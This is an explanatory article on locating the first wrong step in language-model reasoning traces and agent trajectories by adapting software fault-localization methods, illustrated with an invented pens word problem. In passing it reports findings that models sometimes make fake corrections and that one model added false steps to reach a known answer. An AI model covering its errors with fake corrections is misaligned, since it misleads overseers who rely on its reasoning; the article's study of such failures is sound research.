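# Finding the first wrong step in long model reasoning with software fault localization methods

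## Reasoning traces, step labels and software debugging

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On a problem that takes several steps, such as an arithmetic word problem or a proof, current models usually write out those steps before they give an answer. This written sequence of steps is called a reasoning trace. One mistake in the middle of a trace can make every later step wrong, so people who train, test or supervise these models often want to find the first wrong step.

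Programmers have a similar problem when a program gives a wrong output and they have to find the line responsible among hundreds or thousands. Software engineers call this task fault localization, and since the 1980s they have built methods that use test results and the program's behaviour to narrow the search. Researchers have recently begun to try the same methods on reasoning traces.

A small invented problem is enough to see what such a search has to find. Pens cost $2 for a pack of 3. Maya buys 18 pens, pays with $20 and shares the change equally with her brother. How much does each of them get? Suppose a model writes this trace:

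1. 18 / 3 = 6, so Maya needs 6 packs.
2. A pack costs $3.
3. The total is $18.
4. The change is $2.
5. Each of them gets $1.

The right answer is $4, because six packs at $2 cost $12 and leave $8 to share. Step 2 is wrong: the 3 in the problem is the number of pens in a pack, and the price is $2. Steps 3 to 5 all contain wrong amounts, but each follows correctly from the step before it. The first wrong step is the earliest one that is incorrect given the problem and the correct steps before it, which here is step 2. (Real traces are not always so clear about what counts as "first" or as "wrong".)

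### Cutting a trace into steps

Real traces are much longer than five lines. In *TRACE* (2026), gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, averaged 503 tokens in 30 sentences, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, averaged 2,773 tokens in 124 sentences. In a second experiment, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 197 sentences. Agents, models that also use tools to search files, run code or call other services, leave even longer records, called trajectories. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), each step of a trajectory contains the agent's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action it takes and the environment's response. Trajectories often exceed 40 steps when an agent works on a reported issue in a software project, and a long task can run past 100,000 tokens.

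The pens trace has numbered steps, but most traces are running prose, so someone has to decide where each step ends. *TRACES* (2026), a different work from *TRACE*, lists four ways to split a trace: by token or sentence, by paragraph, by special markers that the prompt tells the model to write between thoughts, and by asking a model to split the text. Researchers have not agreed on what a step is, but the paragraph is the most common choice.

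In practice a paragraph ends at a blank line. This rule is easy to apply but rather crude. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) tested it on 200 blank lines from each of two collections of traces, with three language models voting on whether the thought changed there. The thought changed at 33.5% of the blank lines in one collection and 28.0% in the other. Within a single step, it changed in only 2.5% and 1.0% of cases. So a blank-line step seldom mixes two thoughts, but one thought is often spread over several steps. *StepWiser* (2025) gives a typical case, in which a model puts blank lines around an equation and so separates it from the sentence that explains it. A model can be asked to divide the trace instead, but *Reasoning Jury* (2026) points out that the divisions can change from one attempt to the next, and that the model may alter the text while marking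 it up.

How a trace is divided into steps affects any claim about where an error lies. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) cut traces at blank lines, then merge neighbouring blocks until every step has at least 400 tokens. Under that rule, an average DeepSeek-R1 trace of 2,773 tokens would have about six steps, compared with 124 if every sentence were a step. It is much easier to pick the right step out of six than out of 124, but the reader then has much more text to search within that step.

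### What a wrong answer leaves open

Anyone who knows that the answer to the pens problem is $4 can reject the trace from its final answer alone. This check doesn't locate the mistake, because the result would be the same whether the mistake were in step 1 or step 5.

It also mixes different kinds of failure. Subhnil and colleagues distinguish three. In a capability gap, the model almost never reaches the right answer, even when it starts again from the beginning. In a near miss, the trace ends wrongly, but the model could still have reached the right answer from every point they tested. Only the third kind has a single step at which a recoverable trace becomes practically lost, as when a trace sets up a valid approach, makes a sign error and then develops the wrong result. When two small Qwen3 models attempted hard mathematics problems, capability gaps were the most common failure, and fewer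 than half of the wrong traces were recoverable even at the start.

A mistake can also enter a trace long before anyone could notice it. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to find the first bad step in its own failed solution, with a warning that a misreading of the problem can look fine for several steps before it shows up in the wrong answer. The pens trace contains this kind of error. Its arithmetic is correct throughout, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will accept every line.

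Finding the first wrong step takes more skill than checking the answer. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 numbered solutions that three leading models wrote for 79 hard physics questions. Physicists reviewed 174 of the solutions, and two language models debated all of them in a separate review. For the solutions that both reviews covered, they agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6% of cases and on whether there was any error at all in 79.3%. Where both named a first wrong step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time. Chance would have produced about 15% agreement, so the reviews contained real information about where the first error was, but neither could serve as a reference without further work.

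In the same data, 24 of the 154 solutions that reached the correct answer contained a false step. This count is somewhat uncertain because the lead author settled the label himself in 16 of the 24 cases. Even so, a method that starts from wrong answers will miss all such solutions.

### Step labels and process reward models

The most direct remedy is to have someone judge each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) did this for model-written mathematics solutions. People gave each step a label, called a step label, of positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous). The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. It was used to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a trace; the product of the step scores is the score of the whole solution. An outcome reward model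 learns only from whether the final answer is right. When each model chose the best of many candidate solutions, the process reward model chose better, and its choices were correct on 78.2% of a set of test problems. Lightman and colleagues used the labels only up to the first incorrect step, so for a failed solution the labels add the position of that step. Paying skilled people to find these positions is expensive, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes many attempts to replace some or all of the human labels with automatic ones.

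### How a programmer narrows the search

Zoeteweij, Abreu and van Gemund, in *Software Fault Diagnosis*, distinguish a fault, which is a flaw in the code, from a failure, which is the wrong behaviour it causes. Tests reveal failures by running the program on a chosen input and comparing the output with what it should be. A run passes if the output is acceptable and fails if it is not. The oracle is whatever decides this, and it can be a known answer, a checking program, a specification or a person.

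*Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique* (Jones and Harrold, 2005) explains the technique with a 13-line program that should return the middle of three numbers, x, y and z. Line 7 mistakenly copies y instead of x into the result m. The program passes five of six tests. It fails the sixth, where the input is 2, 1, 3 and it returns 1 instead of 2.

During each test, a tool records which lines the program executes. Tarantula then gives every line a suspiciousness score, which ranks the lines by how likely they are to be the fault. The score rises with the share of failing tests that execute the line and falls with the share of passing tests that do.

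| Place in the list | Line | What the line does | Passing tests that execute it (of 5) | Failing tests that execute it (of 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Sets m to y (the bug) | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 6 | Checks whether x < z | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 4 | Checks whether x < y | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 to 7 | 1, 2, 3, 13 | Read the input, set m to z, check whether y < z, print m | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
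| 8 to 13 | 5, 8 to 12 | The other branches | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.00 |

A programmer who starts at the top of this list finds the bug at once. The method used only the test results and the record of executed lines, not the meaning of the code. A person still has to look at line 7 and see that it is wrong.

The list suggests where to look first, but it can mislead. Soremekun, Böhme and Zeller use the same program in *Programmers Should Still Use Slices When Debugging* and describe the core idea as a correlation between the execution of a line and failure. That correlation can be weak even for the true fault. For example, the input 3, 3, 5 also runs line 7, but the test passes because x and y are equal, so copying the wrong one doesn't change the result. Zoeteweij and colleagues give a second example, a function that sorts fractions but swaps only their numerators. The faulty code ran on three of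 six test inputs and produced a wrong output on one. On one of the other two, a later swap undid the error. Similarly, in reasoning, the physics solutions with a false step but a correct answer contain a mistake that the outcome doesn't reveal.

### Running the model again from part of a trace

Huo and colleagues compare an agent's trajectory with the execution record that a programmer inspects. They also note that agents are harder to debug, because a conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails, while an agent can continue with no sign of trouble and deliver a wrong result. The same input can also lead to different behaviour on different attempts, which complicates testing but makes a useful measurement possible.

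A prefix consists of the problem and the first k steps of a trace, so with k = 0 it is the problem alone. The model continues from the prefix to an answer N times. If K of the N continuations end in the right answer, the prefix success rate is K/N. Measuring this rate requires a known answer or some other oracle for outcomes, but nobody has to judge individual steps.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that K/N is only an estimate of the true probability of success from that prefix, and that a second batch of continuations could give a different count. The error is considerable at commonly used sample sizes. If the true probability is 0.5 and N is 16, the standard error is 0.125, so estimates from 0.25 to 0.75 would not be unusual. A small drop between neighbouring steps may therefore be due to chance.

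Suppose a model solves the pens problem in nine of ten attempts. After step 1, which is correct, the success rate should stay near nine in ten. After step 2, most continuations will multiply six packs by $3 and answer $1. A few may reread the problem and correct the price, so the rate might fall only to one in ten. The drop between the first and second prefixes suggests that step 2 is wrong.

In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) took failed traces by a small Qwen3 model on problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. They cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from every cut. In the examples they plot, the success rate is high at early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low. With ten cuts per trace, the drop can be located only to a stretch of text, and someone would still have to find the step where the rate fell.

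Subhnil and colleagues measured far more traces and found a less regular pattern. The success rate can be zero at one prefix and higher at a later one, so they count a trace as lost only from the step after which no tested prefix succeeds more than 10% of the time. The rate was usually already low just before that step, and only some traces stayed above 25% until then. When the failure comes from a capability gap, the rate is low from the start, so there is no drop to find. The rate measures how often a particular model succeeds from a given point, so a model that reliably corrects its own mistakes can score highly even after a wrong step.

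A model may still learn something about individual steps from outcomes alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that marks each step of a trace as valid or invalid given the steps before it, then predicts whether the whole trace is correct. Training rewards only the prediction about the whole trace, but the step marks can later serve as labels. This approach requires training a checker, whereas fault localization would need only a set of runs, their outcomes and the ability to rerun the model. Can it find step 2 of the pens trace, and the equivalent step in a trace of several hundred sentences, without a person reading every step?

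## What counts as the first wrong step

To measure whether a method finds the first wrong step, researchers must define that step. It could be the earliest false statement, the step where a careful reader would stop, or the step whose correction would fix the answer. Step 2 of the pens trace fits all three definitions. In longer traces these can be different steps, but researchers often use one name for all of them.

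### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), puts a third term, error, between fault and failure. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. *Detecting Faults vs. Revealing Failures*, by Ayad, AlBlwi and Mili, applies the term to software, where an error is a wrong state of the running program.

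In the pens trace, the fault is the misreading in step 2, the errors are the wrong amounts that the trace carries from then on, and the failure is the answer of $1. Steps 3 to 5 contain errors but no new fault. (This treats the trace as the thing to repair. Someone who wanted to repair the model would look for the fault in whatever made it misread the problem.)

A fault does not always lead to a failure, as with the function that sorted fractions. Avizienis and colleagues call a fault dormant while it causes no error, and an error latent while nobody has detected it.

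### Four possible targets

Under the definition used so far, the first wrong step is the earliest incorrect one. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts to find this step in model-written mathematics solutions and published 3,400 labelled cases in *ProcessBench*. Each label gives the position of the earliest error, or −1 if every step is correct. An error can be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept, or a missing condition or justification that affects the solution's validity. The experts did not label steps after the earliest error, because it is debatable whether a later step is correct when it follows validly from a wrong value, as in the pens trace.

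A checker that reads from the beginning gives a slightly different target, the first step it rejects. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) define this as the smallest i for which the problem and the accepted steps before i do not support step i, or infinity if there is no such step. In practice the checker is often a model that scores each step, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) locates the error at the first step that scores below 0.5.

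A perfect checker would first reject the earliest incorrect step, but a real checker may miss that step and reject a later one. If Maya had paid with $15 instead of $20, a checker that didn't compare the solution with the prices in the problem would accept the incorrect $3 price in step 2 and the resulting $18 total, then reject step 4 because the change came out at minus $3. Some methods try to trace the mistake from the step where it becomes visible back to the step where it began.

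A checker can also reject a correct step. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a proof with a line of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. In one example, a step uses the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but the Lean line names this fact in a form that the library does not accept. The check fails, so the sound step is labeled as misapplying a theorem.

Research on agents often uses a definition based on repair, the decisive error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, state it formally for systems in which several agents take turns. Let Z(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent i makes at step t and replace it with a correct action. Leave the earlier steps unchanged and adjust the later ones "accordingly to ensure correctness". Call the result τ(i,t). The mistake is decisive if

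Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the target is the earliest one. Zhang and colleagues used this definition to label the 184 failed runs in the Who&When dataset.

A trace by a single model has only one agent, so only t matters. In the pens trace, we can reach the right answer by correcting the price in step 2, replacing $18 with $12 in step 3, or writing $4 in step 5. If each of these steps counts as a mistake, steps 2 to 5 all meet the condition, and only the rule of choosing the smallest t singles out step 2. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adopts the same rule and attributes it to the benchmark's annotation protocol.

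Which mistake counts as decisive also depends on what happens to the later actions. If someone corrects all the later mistakes too, the earliest mistake is always decisive, even if it was harmless. If the later mistakes stay, one of them may still ruin the run, and the correction at step t then appears to have no effect. If the agents run again from step t, the result may differ between attempts. Three experts labeled Who&When by reading the logs and picking out the most severe mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues say that severity can be subjective.

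Researchers who measure prefix success rates look instead for the earliest step after which success becomes unlikely, or the loss point for short. The 10% rule that Subhnil and colleagues use is one way to define it.

The loss point, like the prefix success rate, depends on the model as well as the trace. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) labelled the steps of 1,000 solutions by sampling continuations, once with a Qwen model and once with a Llama model. The two sets of labels matched on only 79% of steps, and less often in longer solutions.

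Some published definitions mix these targets. *AutoPRM* (2024) asks annotators for the first step that is incorrect or that makes the right solution unreachable unless the model revises it, combining the earliest incorrect step with the loss point. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, define a decisive error as an action that puts the system into a state from which failure is inevitable unless a later action leads out of it. This is closer to a loss point than to Zhang and colleagues' repair test, yet Ge and colleagues evaluate their method on the Who&When labels. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the target as the earliest critical error but predicts the step with the lowest reward, which need not be the earliest. These shortcuts may work in practice, but low accuracy could mean either that the method failed or that it found a different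 target.

### Where the targets come apart

Long traces often contain mistakes that the model later corrects. After step 2 of the pens trace, the model might write that 3 is the number of pens and that a pack costs $2, and go on to answer $4. Step 2 is still the earliest incorrect step, and a good checker would reject it. But the run succeeded, so it has no decisive error, and the prefix success rate may barely have changed. Labels based on sampled continuations can therefore mark step 2 as correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to prevent this by asking a language model whether a successful continuation explicitly revised the step. If it did, the continuation counts as a failure for that step.

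The steps after a mistake also need a rule. Yang and colleagues label a step incorrect if it builds on the mistake, and correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a sound new approach. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for agents, under which steps that depend on a mistake stay wrong until the agent corrects it or moves to an unrelated subtask. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) suggests replacing the linear prefix with a graph of results that the model can add to, change or delete from, so that deleting a wrong result removes the mistake from the graph. These rules rely on the correction being genuine, and *FoE* (2026) finds that models sometimes refuse to correct an error or make a fake correction.

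These choices affect how well a process reward model appears to work. Yang and colleagues tested three such models on solutions with correct final answers. The models correctly judged 79% to 98% of the solutions in which every step was correct, and 27% to 88% of those with mistakes that were corrected later in the trace. Yang and colleagues count the corrected solutions as correct, but someone looking for the first wrong step might agree with some of the rejections.

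A wrong step can also lead to a right answer without being repaired. Suppose step 2 misreads the price as $3 and step 3 miscalculates 6 times 3 as 12. The two errors cancel, so the change is still $8 and the answer is still $4. A checker that looks only at arithmetic rejects step 3, but correcting only that step would make the answer wrong. The earliest incorrect step is still step 2, and there is no decisive error because the final answer is correct.

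Solutions to hard problems often reach the correct final answer despite containing a wrong step. Among the *ProcessBench* solutions with a correct final answer, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for the MATH collection, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two collections of olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

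Omissions are harder to locate. Asked for every number whose square is 9, a model might write that 3 × 3 = 9, that 3 is a solution, and that the answer is 3. The calculation is correct, but the missing case, −3, has no step to label. One annotator might blame the last line, which implies no other solutions exist, and another might blame the point where the model should have considered −3. The definition of a decisive error does not quite fit, because it involves replacing an action, while this repair requires adding one. The loss point comes late because the model can still add −3 until it gives its answer.

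Missing justifications cause a similar difficulty. ProcessBench counts one as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, while *LeanPRM* marks the first unjustified step even if the step is true. Its verifier should therefore sometimes flag an earlier step than the ProcessBench experts did. It did so 158, 236 and 379 times at three successive points in one training run. The developers think the difference in criteria explains most of the gap in their ProcessBench results, but they have not tested this directly.

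A poor strategy may involve no incorrect step. A model that adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time can get every line right and still run out of space. The loss point may then be the line where it chose the method. The labelling instructions of Lightman and colleagues use "neutral" for a step that is correct but brings the solution no closer, and early in their work, solutions often got stuck in long series of neutral steps. Fan and colleagues also have a neutral label, which covers an agent that opens a valid web address and gets an error page. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, distinguish abandoning an approach that could still succeed from making a deduction that earlier results do not support. They find that abandonment mainly wastes tokens, while unsupported deductions more often spoil the answer.

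The repair test can fail when a trace contains two independent mistakes. Suppose step 1 of the pens trace also has the wrong number of packs, 18 / 3 = 5. Correcting only step 1 gives the earlier answer of $1. Correcting only step 2 gives five packs at $2, change of $10 and an answer of $5. Neither correction produces $4, so on a strict reading the trace has no decisive error. If the repair also corrects later mistakes, step 1 becomes decisive.

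It is not clear how often failed runs contain several independent mistakes. Fan and colleagues labelled between 32% and 65% of the steps in failed runs as incorrect, depending on the dataset, and concluded that failure comes from an accumulation of local mistakes. But their labelling rule also marks every step that depends on an earlier mistake as incorrect, so one early mistake per run could produce the same percentages.

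Finally, a step may contain several inferences. If one paragraph of the pens trace contained the price, the total and the change, all four targets could fall in that paragraph, and a method could find the paragraph without telling the misreading from the arithmetic. A paragraph may also contain both a mistake and its correction, so it is unclear how to label the paragraph. To make the steps more even in size, Zheng and colleagues removed the line breaks from the ProcessBench solutions and had a language model insert new ones.

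The most useful target depends on the purpose. Someone labeling steps wants to train or test a process reward model. Someone debugging a model or an agent wants to change it so that a failure does not happen again. An overseer has to decide whether to accept a particular result.

| Case | Label-maker | Debugger | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake that the trace later corrects | Earliest incorrect step, with a separate label for the correction | None, unless the detour is costly; then the earliest incorrect step | First rejected step that the trace never repairs |
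| Wrong step, right answer | Earliest incorrect step | Earliest incorrect step, which may cause a failure on another problem | Earliest incorrect step, if the argument matters as well as the answer |
| Missing case | Earliest incorrect step, with a written rule for omissions | Decisive error, if the repair may insert a step | First rejected step, usually the claim that needs the missing case |
| Poor but valid strategy | None; a neutral label | Loss point | None, if the result is sound |
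| Two independent mistakes | Earliest incorrect step | Earliest incorrect step, then the next one after a new run | First rejected step |
| Several inferences in one step | Earliest incorrect step, after a finer division | Decisive error, after a finer division | First rejected step |

An overseer can often reject a result because of an error found late in the reasoning, since one sound objection is enough. But someone debugging the reasoning who stops at that error may fix only a symptom of an earlier mistake.

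### Traces with no unique first wrong step

Even a precise definition may not identify a single step. *On faults and faulty programs* (Mili, Frias and Jaoua, 2014) argues that neither the location nor the number of faults in a program is unique, because programmers can correct it in many ways, with different numbers of changes. Ayad and colleagues add that a programmer who blames one part of a program typically assumes the other parts are right.

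The same can happen in a short piece of reasoning. Here is another solution to the pens problem:

1. Let n be the number of packs.
2. n = 18.
3. At $2/3 each, they cost $12.
4. The change is $8.
5. Each of them gets $4.

Step 2 contradicts step 1, so under the usual definition step 2 is the earliest incorrect step. But if step 1 said "pens" instead of "packs", the whole solution would be correct, so a reader could reasonably say the model's mistake was in step 1.

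Agents leave more room for disagreement because a task often has several valid plans. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another accepts a plan that starts with code, so they blame different steps. Three experts marked the steps they held responsible in 289 runs, and all three marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked. This figure may overstate real disagreement, since the experts could mark any number of steps and some marks may be mistakes. Still, when the ProcessBench experts had to name only the earliest error, about 30% of solutions were discarded, mostly because no three of up to five experts agreed.

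In and colleagues propose accepting a set of steps as the error's location. For each step, they record why an expert blamed it and what the agent should have done instead, and they rank the steps by the share of experts who marked them. The ranking suits fault localization, which already produces ranked lists.

A set needs a limit, or a method could be right whichever step it picked. One possible condition is that replacing the step and recomputing whatever depends on it can leave no incorrect steps. In the original pens trace, only step 2 meets this condition, because correcting the total in step 3 would leave the false price in place. In the solution that starts with n, both step 1 and step 2 meet it. If a trace has two independent mistakes, no single step meets it, and the set would have to contain pairs of steps.

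## What plays the part of the program, the run and the test

Fault localization assumes a fixed program that a tester can run on many inputs. Tarantula could rank the lines of its 13-line example because six tests ran different combinations of the same lines. A reasoning trace is the record of one run on one problem, and a second attempt would produce different sentences. To apply these methods to a trace, researchers have to decide what corresponds to the program, what counts as a run and what makes a run pass or fail. They have tried treating the trace as the program, treating the model as the program, and checking every step of a single run against a set of rules.

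### The trace as the program

We can read the pens trace as a short program. It divides the number of pens by 3, multiplies the result by 3, subtracts that from 20 and halves what is left. We can also run it on an altered problem. If Maya buys 6 pens instead of 18, it returns $7, but the right answer is $8.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) automated this idea for LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, on grade-school word problems. A script turns the equations in a trace into a program, changes one number in the problem and computes the program's new answer. The model then solves the altered problem once from the beginning. If the two answers match, the result supports the trace, and otherwise it refutes the trace. This check doesn't require the correct answer to either problem. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. When they don't know the correct output for an input,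 they check whether the outputs for related inputs are consistent.

Of 1,319 test problems, 71% allowed such a test. Hegde reports results for the 847 of these where the script could also extract an answer from the original trace. Of those traces, 31.6% were correct, compared with 60.6% of the ones the test supported. A refutation was less informative, because the test refuted 83.6% of the wrong traces but also 45.5% of the correct ones. One reason is that the model solved only 28.6% of the altered problems, so a sound program's output often differed from the model's wrong answer.

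Hegde also compared the programs from 1,500 other traces with the true answers to the altered problems. Programs from correct traces matched the true answer 77.9% of the time, and those from wrong traces 7.2%. This suggests that a reliable oracle would remove about half of the false results.

A stronger model should cause fewer false alarms, although Hegde hasn't tested this. The method would still miss mistakes that the model repeats. For example, if the model misreads the price again when Maya buys 6 pens, it answers $7, and the test supports the wrong trace. The test failed to refute 40 of the 180 testable traces that carried out a wrong plan correctly.

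This approach drops any part of a trace that isn't a calculation, so it can't handle most proofs. It also evaluates the trace only as a whole, because Hegde compares just the final answers. Comparing the intermediate amounts might locate the error. With 6 pens, the program and a correct solution both begin with two packs and first differ at the price. But this comparison would work only if both solved the problem the same way.

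### The model as the program

The model can also play the part of the program, with each sampled trace as a run. Ge and colleagues do this for agents by running each failed task 20 more times and looking at which actions occur in the failing and passing runs. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) uses the same arrangement.

In ordinary testing the input changes from run to run, but here it stays the same and only the model's random choices differ. Comparing runs can therefore trace a failure only to choices that the model makes in some runs and not in others. If the model misreads the price of a pack in every run, there is no run with the correct price to compare against.

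When a task has no passing runs, Tarantula gives the same score to every action that occurs in any failing run. Ge and colleagues counted a result as correct only if the responsible action alone had the highest score, and Tarantula was correct in 2.2% of cases. Four other standard formulas, which can still give higher scores to actions that occur in more of the failing runs, were correct in 21% to 22%. Software engineers sometimes lack passing runs too. *Efficient Black-Box Fault Localization for System-Level Test Code Using Large Language Models* (2025) deals with faults in the test script itself, where there is a single failing run and nothing to compare it with.

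*Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* points out that agents often repair their own errors, so passing runs may contain the faulty action too. Researchers must also decide when differently worded steps in two samples are the same step.

Repeated runs can be slow and expensive. Ge and colleagues needed 105 minutes on average to diagnose one failure, and 248 minutes for the more complex, hand-built system. *TrajAudit* (2026) puts the average cost of one run on a coding task at nearly $1, so 20 runs would cost almost $20 for each failure.

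### Checks at every step

Programmers often write conditions into their code, such as that an account balance must never be negative, and the program reports any violation. A similar condition for the pens trace might be that every price must match one in the problem. Step 2 violates this condition, and a checker can detect that without a second run.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, have a language model write such rules for agents. The model bases some rules on the agent's tool descriptions and any written policy, and others on the run so far. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and an assertion to check. For example, after an agent reports that a shop has 11 T-shirt options, a rule checks that number by counting the options in the shop's data. Code checks some of the rules and a language model checks the rest. The system logs each violation with its step number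 and the evidence, and another model uses this log and the trajectory to choose the responsible step.

The target is the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. The log raised the judge's accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7% on retail tasks with a written policy, but only from 32.6% to 34.1% on long web and file tasks without one. A cheaper version that writes all the rules at once cost $0.18 per trajectory, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

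This approach gives up the comparison between success and failure. A violation shows that a step broke a rule, but the breach may not have affected the outcome, or it may be a late symptom. In one of Barke and colleagues' examples, an agent wrongly believed it had downloaded a PDF and planned its work on that basis. The system focused instead on step 51, where a safety filter blocked the agent.

### Known answers, agreement and judges

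All of these methods need an oracle. Methods that compare runs only need it to judge each run's outcome, while methods that check a single step need it to judge that step. Judging outcomes is easy for mathematics problems with a known answer, but it can be hard for agents because the same request can have several acceptable responses, as Huo and colleagues point out. A test has to allow for this variation and still catch real failures.

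When the correct answer is unknown, researchers often treat the most common answer among several samples as correct. Hegde objects that this measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is correct, and that a model that misreads a question tends to do so every time. If seven of ten samples wrongly assume that a pack of pens costs $3, the majority answer is $1 and the three correct samples count as failures. A localization method would then search the correct traces for a fault.

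A language model can judge either outcomes or steps, and it can read any kind of trace. But its judgments may be wrong, even when it is given the right answer. Ge and colleagues compared several ways of asking GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to find the responsible step in the Who&When runs. When it read the whole run at once, it was right in about 10% of cases, with or without the answer. When it judged one step at a time, giving it the answer raised its accuracy from 13.3% to 19.7%. Choosing a step at random would give 14.4%. Newer judges do better. GPT-5 reached 32.6% without a log on Barke and colleagues' web and file tasks, which use runs from the same collection but with different labels.

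### A reference solution

A worked solution gives a judge more to compare against than a final answer does. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested how much this helps. They asked six models to find the first wrong step in incorrect solutions, giving them either no reference, a correct solution from the dataset, or a corrected version of the incorrect solution. Each model wrote the corrected version itself, using the dataset's solution and keeping as much of the original reasoning as possible.

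The table shows the results for four of the models on 2,077 solutions from PRM800K. Choosing a step at random would be right 9.5% of the time on these solutions.

| Model | No reference | Reference solution | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

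These models date from 2024, so the percentages are probably a poor guide to current ones. The difficulty with reference solutions is more general, because two solutions to the same problem may have different steps. For instance, a reference for the pens problem might multiply 18 pens by $2/3 each, leaving no price per pack to compare with step 2. A corrected version avoids this mismatch if the correction is sound, but Qwen2.5-72B-Math often left the first mistake in place and added false steps later to reach the known answer.

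Models also tended to place misreadings of the question much later in the solution than they occurred. A model's ability to solve a problem had little to do with its ability to find the mistake in someone else's solution.

### A written specification

A specification states what a result or a step must satisfy. Even an exact specification may not locate a fault. In Dafny, a programming language, programmers write conditions alongside the code and a verifier checks whether the code meets them. When the check fails, the verifier reports the violated condition and one example of how the program can violate it. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization*, note that many lines could be responsible for one such failure, so they add a separate ranking of the lines.

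Agents usually have no complete specification, so a model has to write one. *Specification-Based Fault Localization for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Aksoy, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, adapts Barke and colleagues' method to logs from six agent systems. GPT-4o derives general rules from the agents' instructions, roles and tools, and writes three or five more at each step. The system rechecks every rule at later steps but records only the first violation of each. GPT-4o then identifies the agent and step at fault and assigns one of 14 failure types.

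Aksoy could test only whether the system identified the type of failure, because the human labels don't include the step. With three rules per step, the system identified the main type in 6 of 18 logs, compared with 1 for GPT-4o without the rules. But annotators often assigned several types to one log. If any of them counts as correct, which Aksoy considers the fairer measure, the system got 7 right and GPT-4o got 4. For the three broad families of failure, the system got 11 right and GPT-4o got 10. With so few logs, these differences are weak evidence that the rules help.

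A second set of 14 failed runs shows how much the method depends on available documents. The logs contained no instructions or role descriptions, and the system could not derive general rules for 13 of them. The rules it wrote at each step still raised average accuracy on the main type from 0% to 25.7% over ten repetitions, although a language model had also supplied the labels. The system missed all five cases in which an agent failed mainly because it didn't stop when it should have, and none of its rule types counted repeated attempts.

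### Proof checkers and logic solvers

Mechanical checks avoid the inconsistency of a model judge, but they can find errors only in what they check. Hegde used a computer algebra system to check every equation in the traces, and 67.1% of the wrong traces contained no false equation. The model had often misread the question or chosen the wrong calculation and then done the arithmetic correctly.

A proof checker such as Lean can check much more than arithmetic. It accepts a step only if the step follows from the stated assumptions by fixed rules. But it can't check whether those assumptions describe the intended problem. Suppose someone translates the pens problem into Lean but copies the price of $3 from the trace. Lean will accept the calculation that follows, even though it solves a different problem.

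The translation can hide a mistake or introduce a new one. *FaithformBench* (2026) requires a translation to preserve the errors in a step and add none. *HERMES* (2025) translates each Lean statement back into ordinary language and asks a model whether it still means the same as the original. *FaithSieve* (2026) has a model compare the original and the translation on points such as the objects involved and the direction of an implication. Both methods rely on a language model to compare meanings, which Lean can't do. *LeanPRM* avoids translating an existing proof by asking for each Lean line and its plain-language explanation together, but the two still have to match.

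False alarms remain a problem. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts reviewed 137 proofs written in ordinary language and found 56 fully correct. The Lean-based system marked 11 of those 56 as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete.

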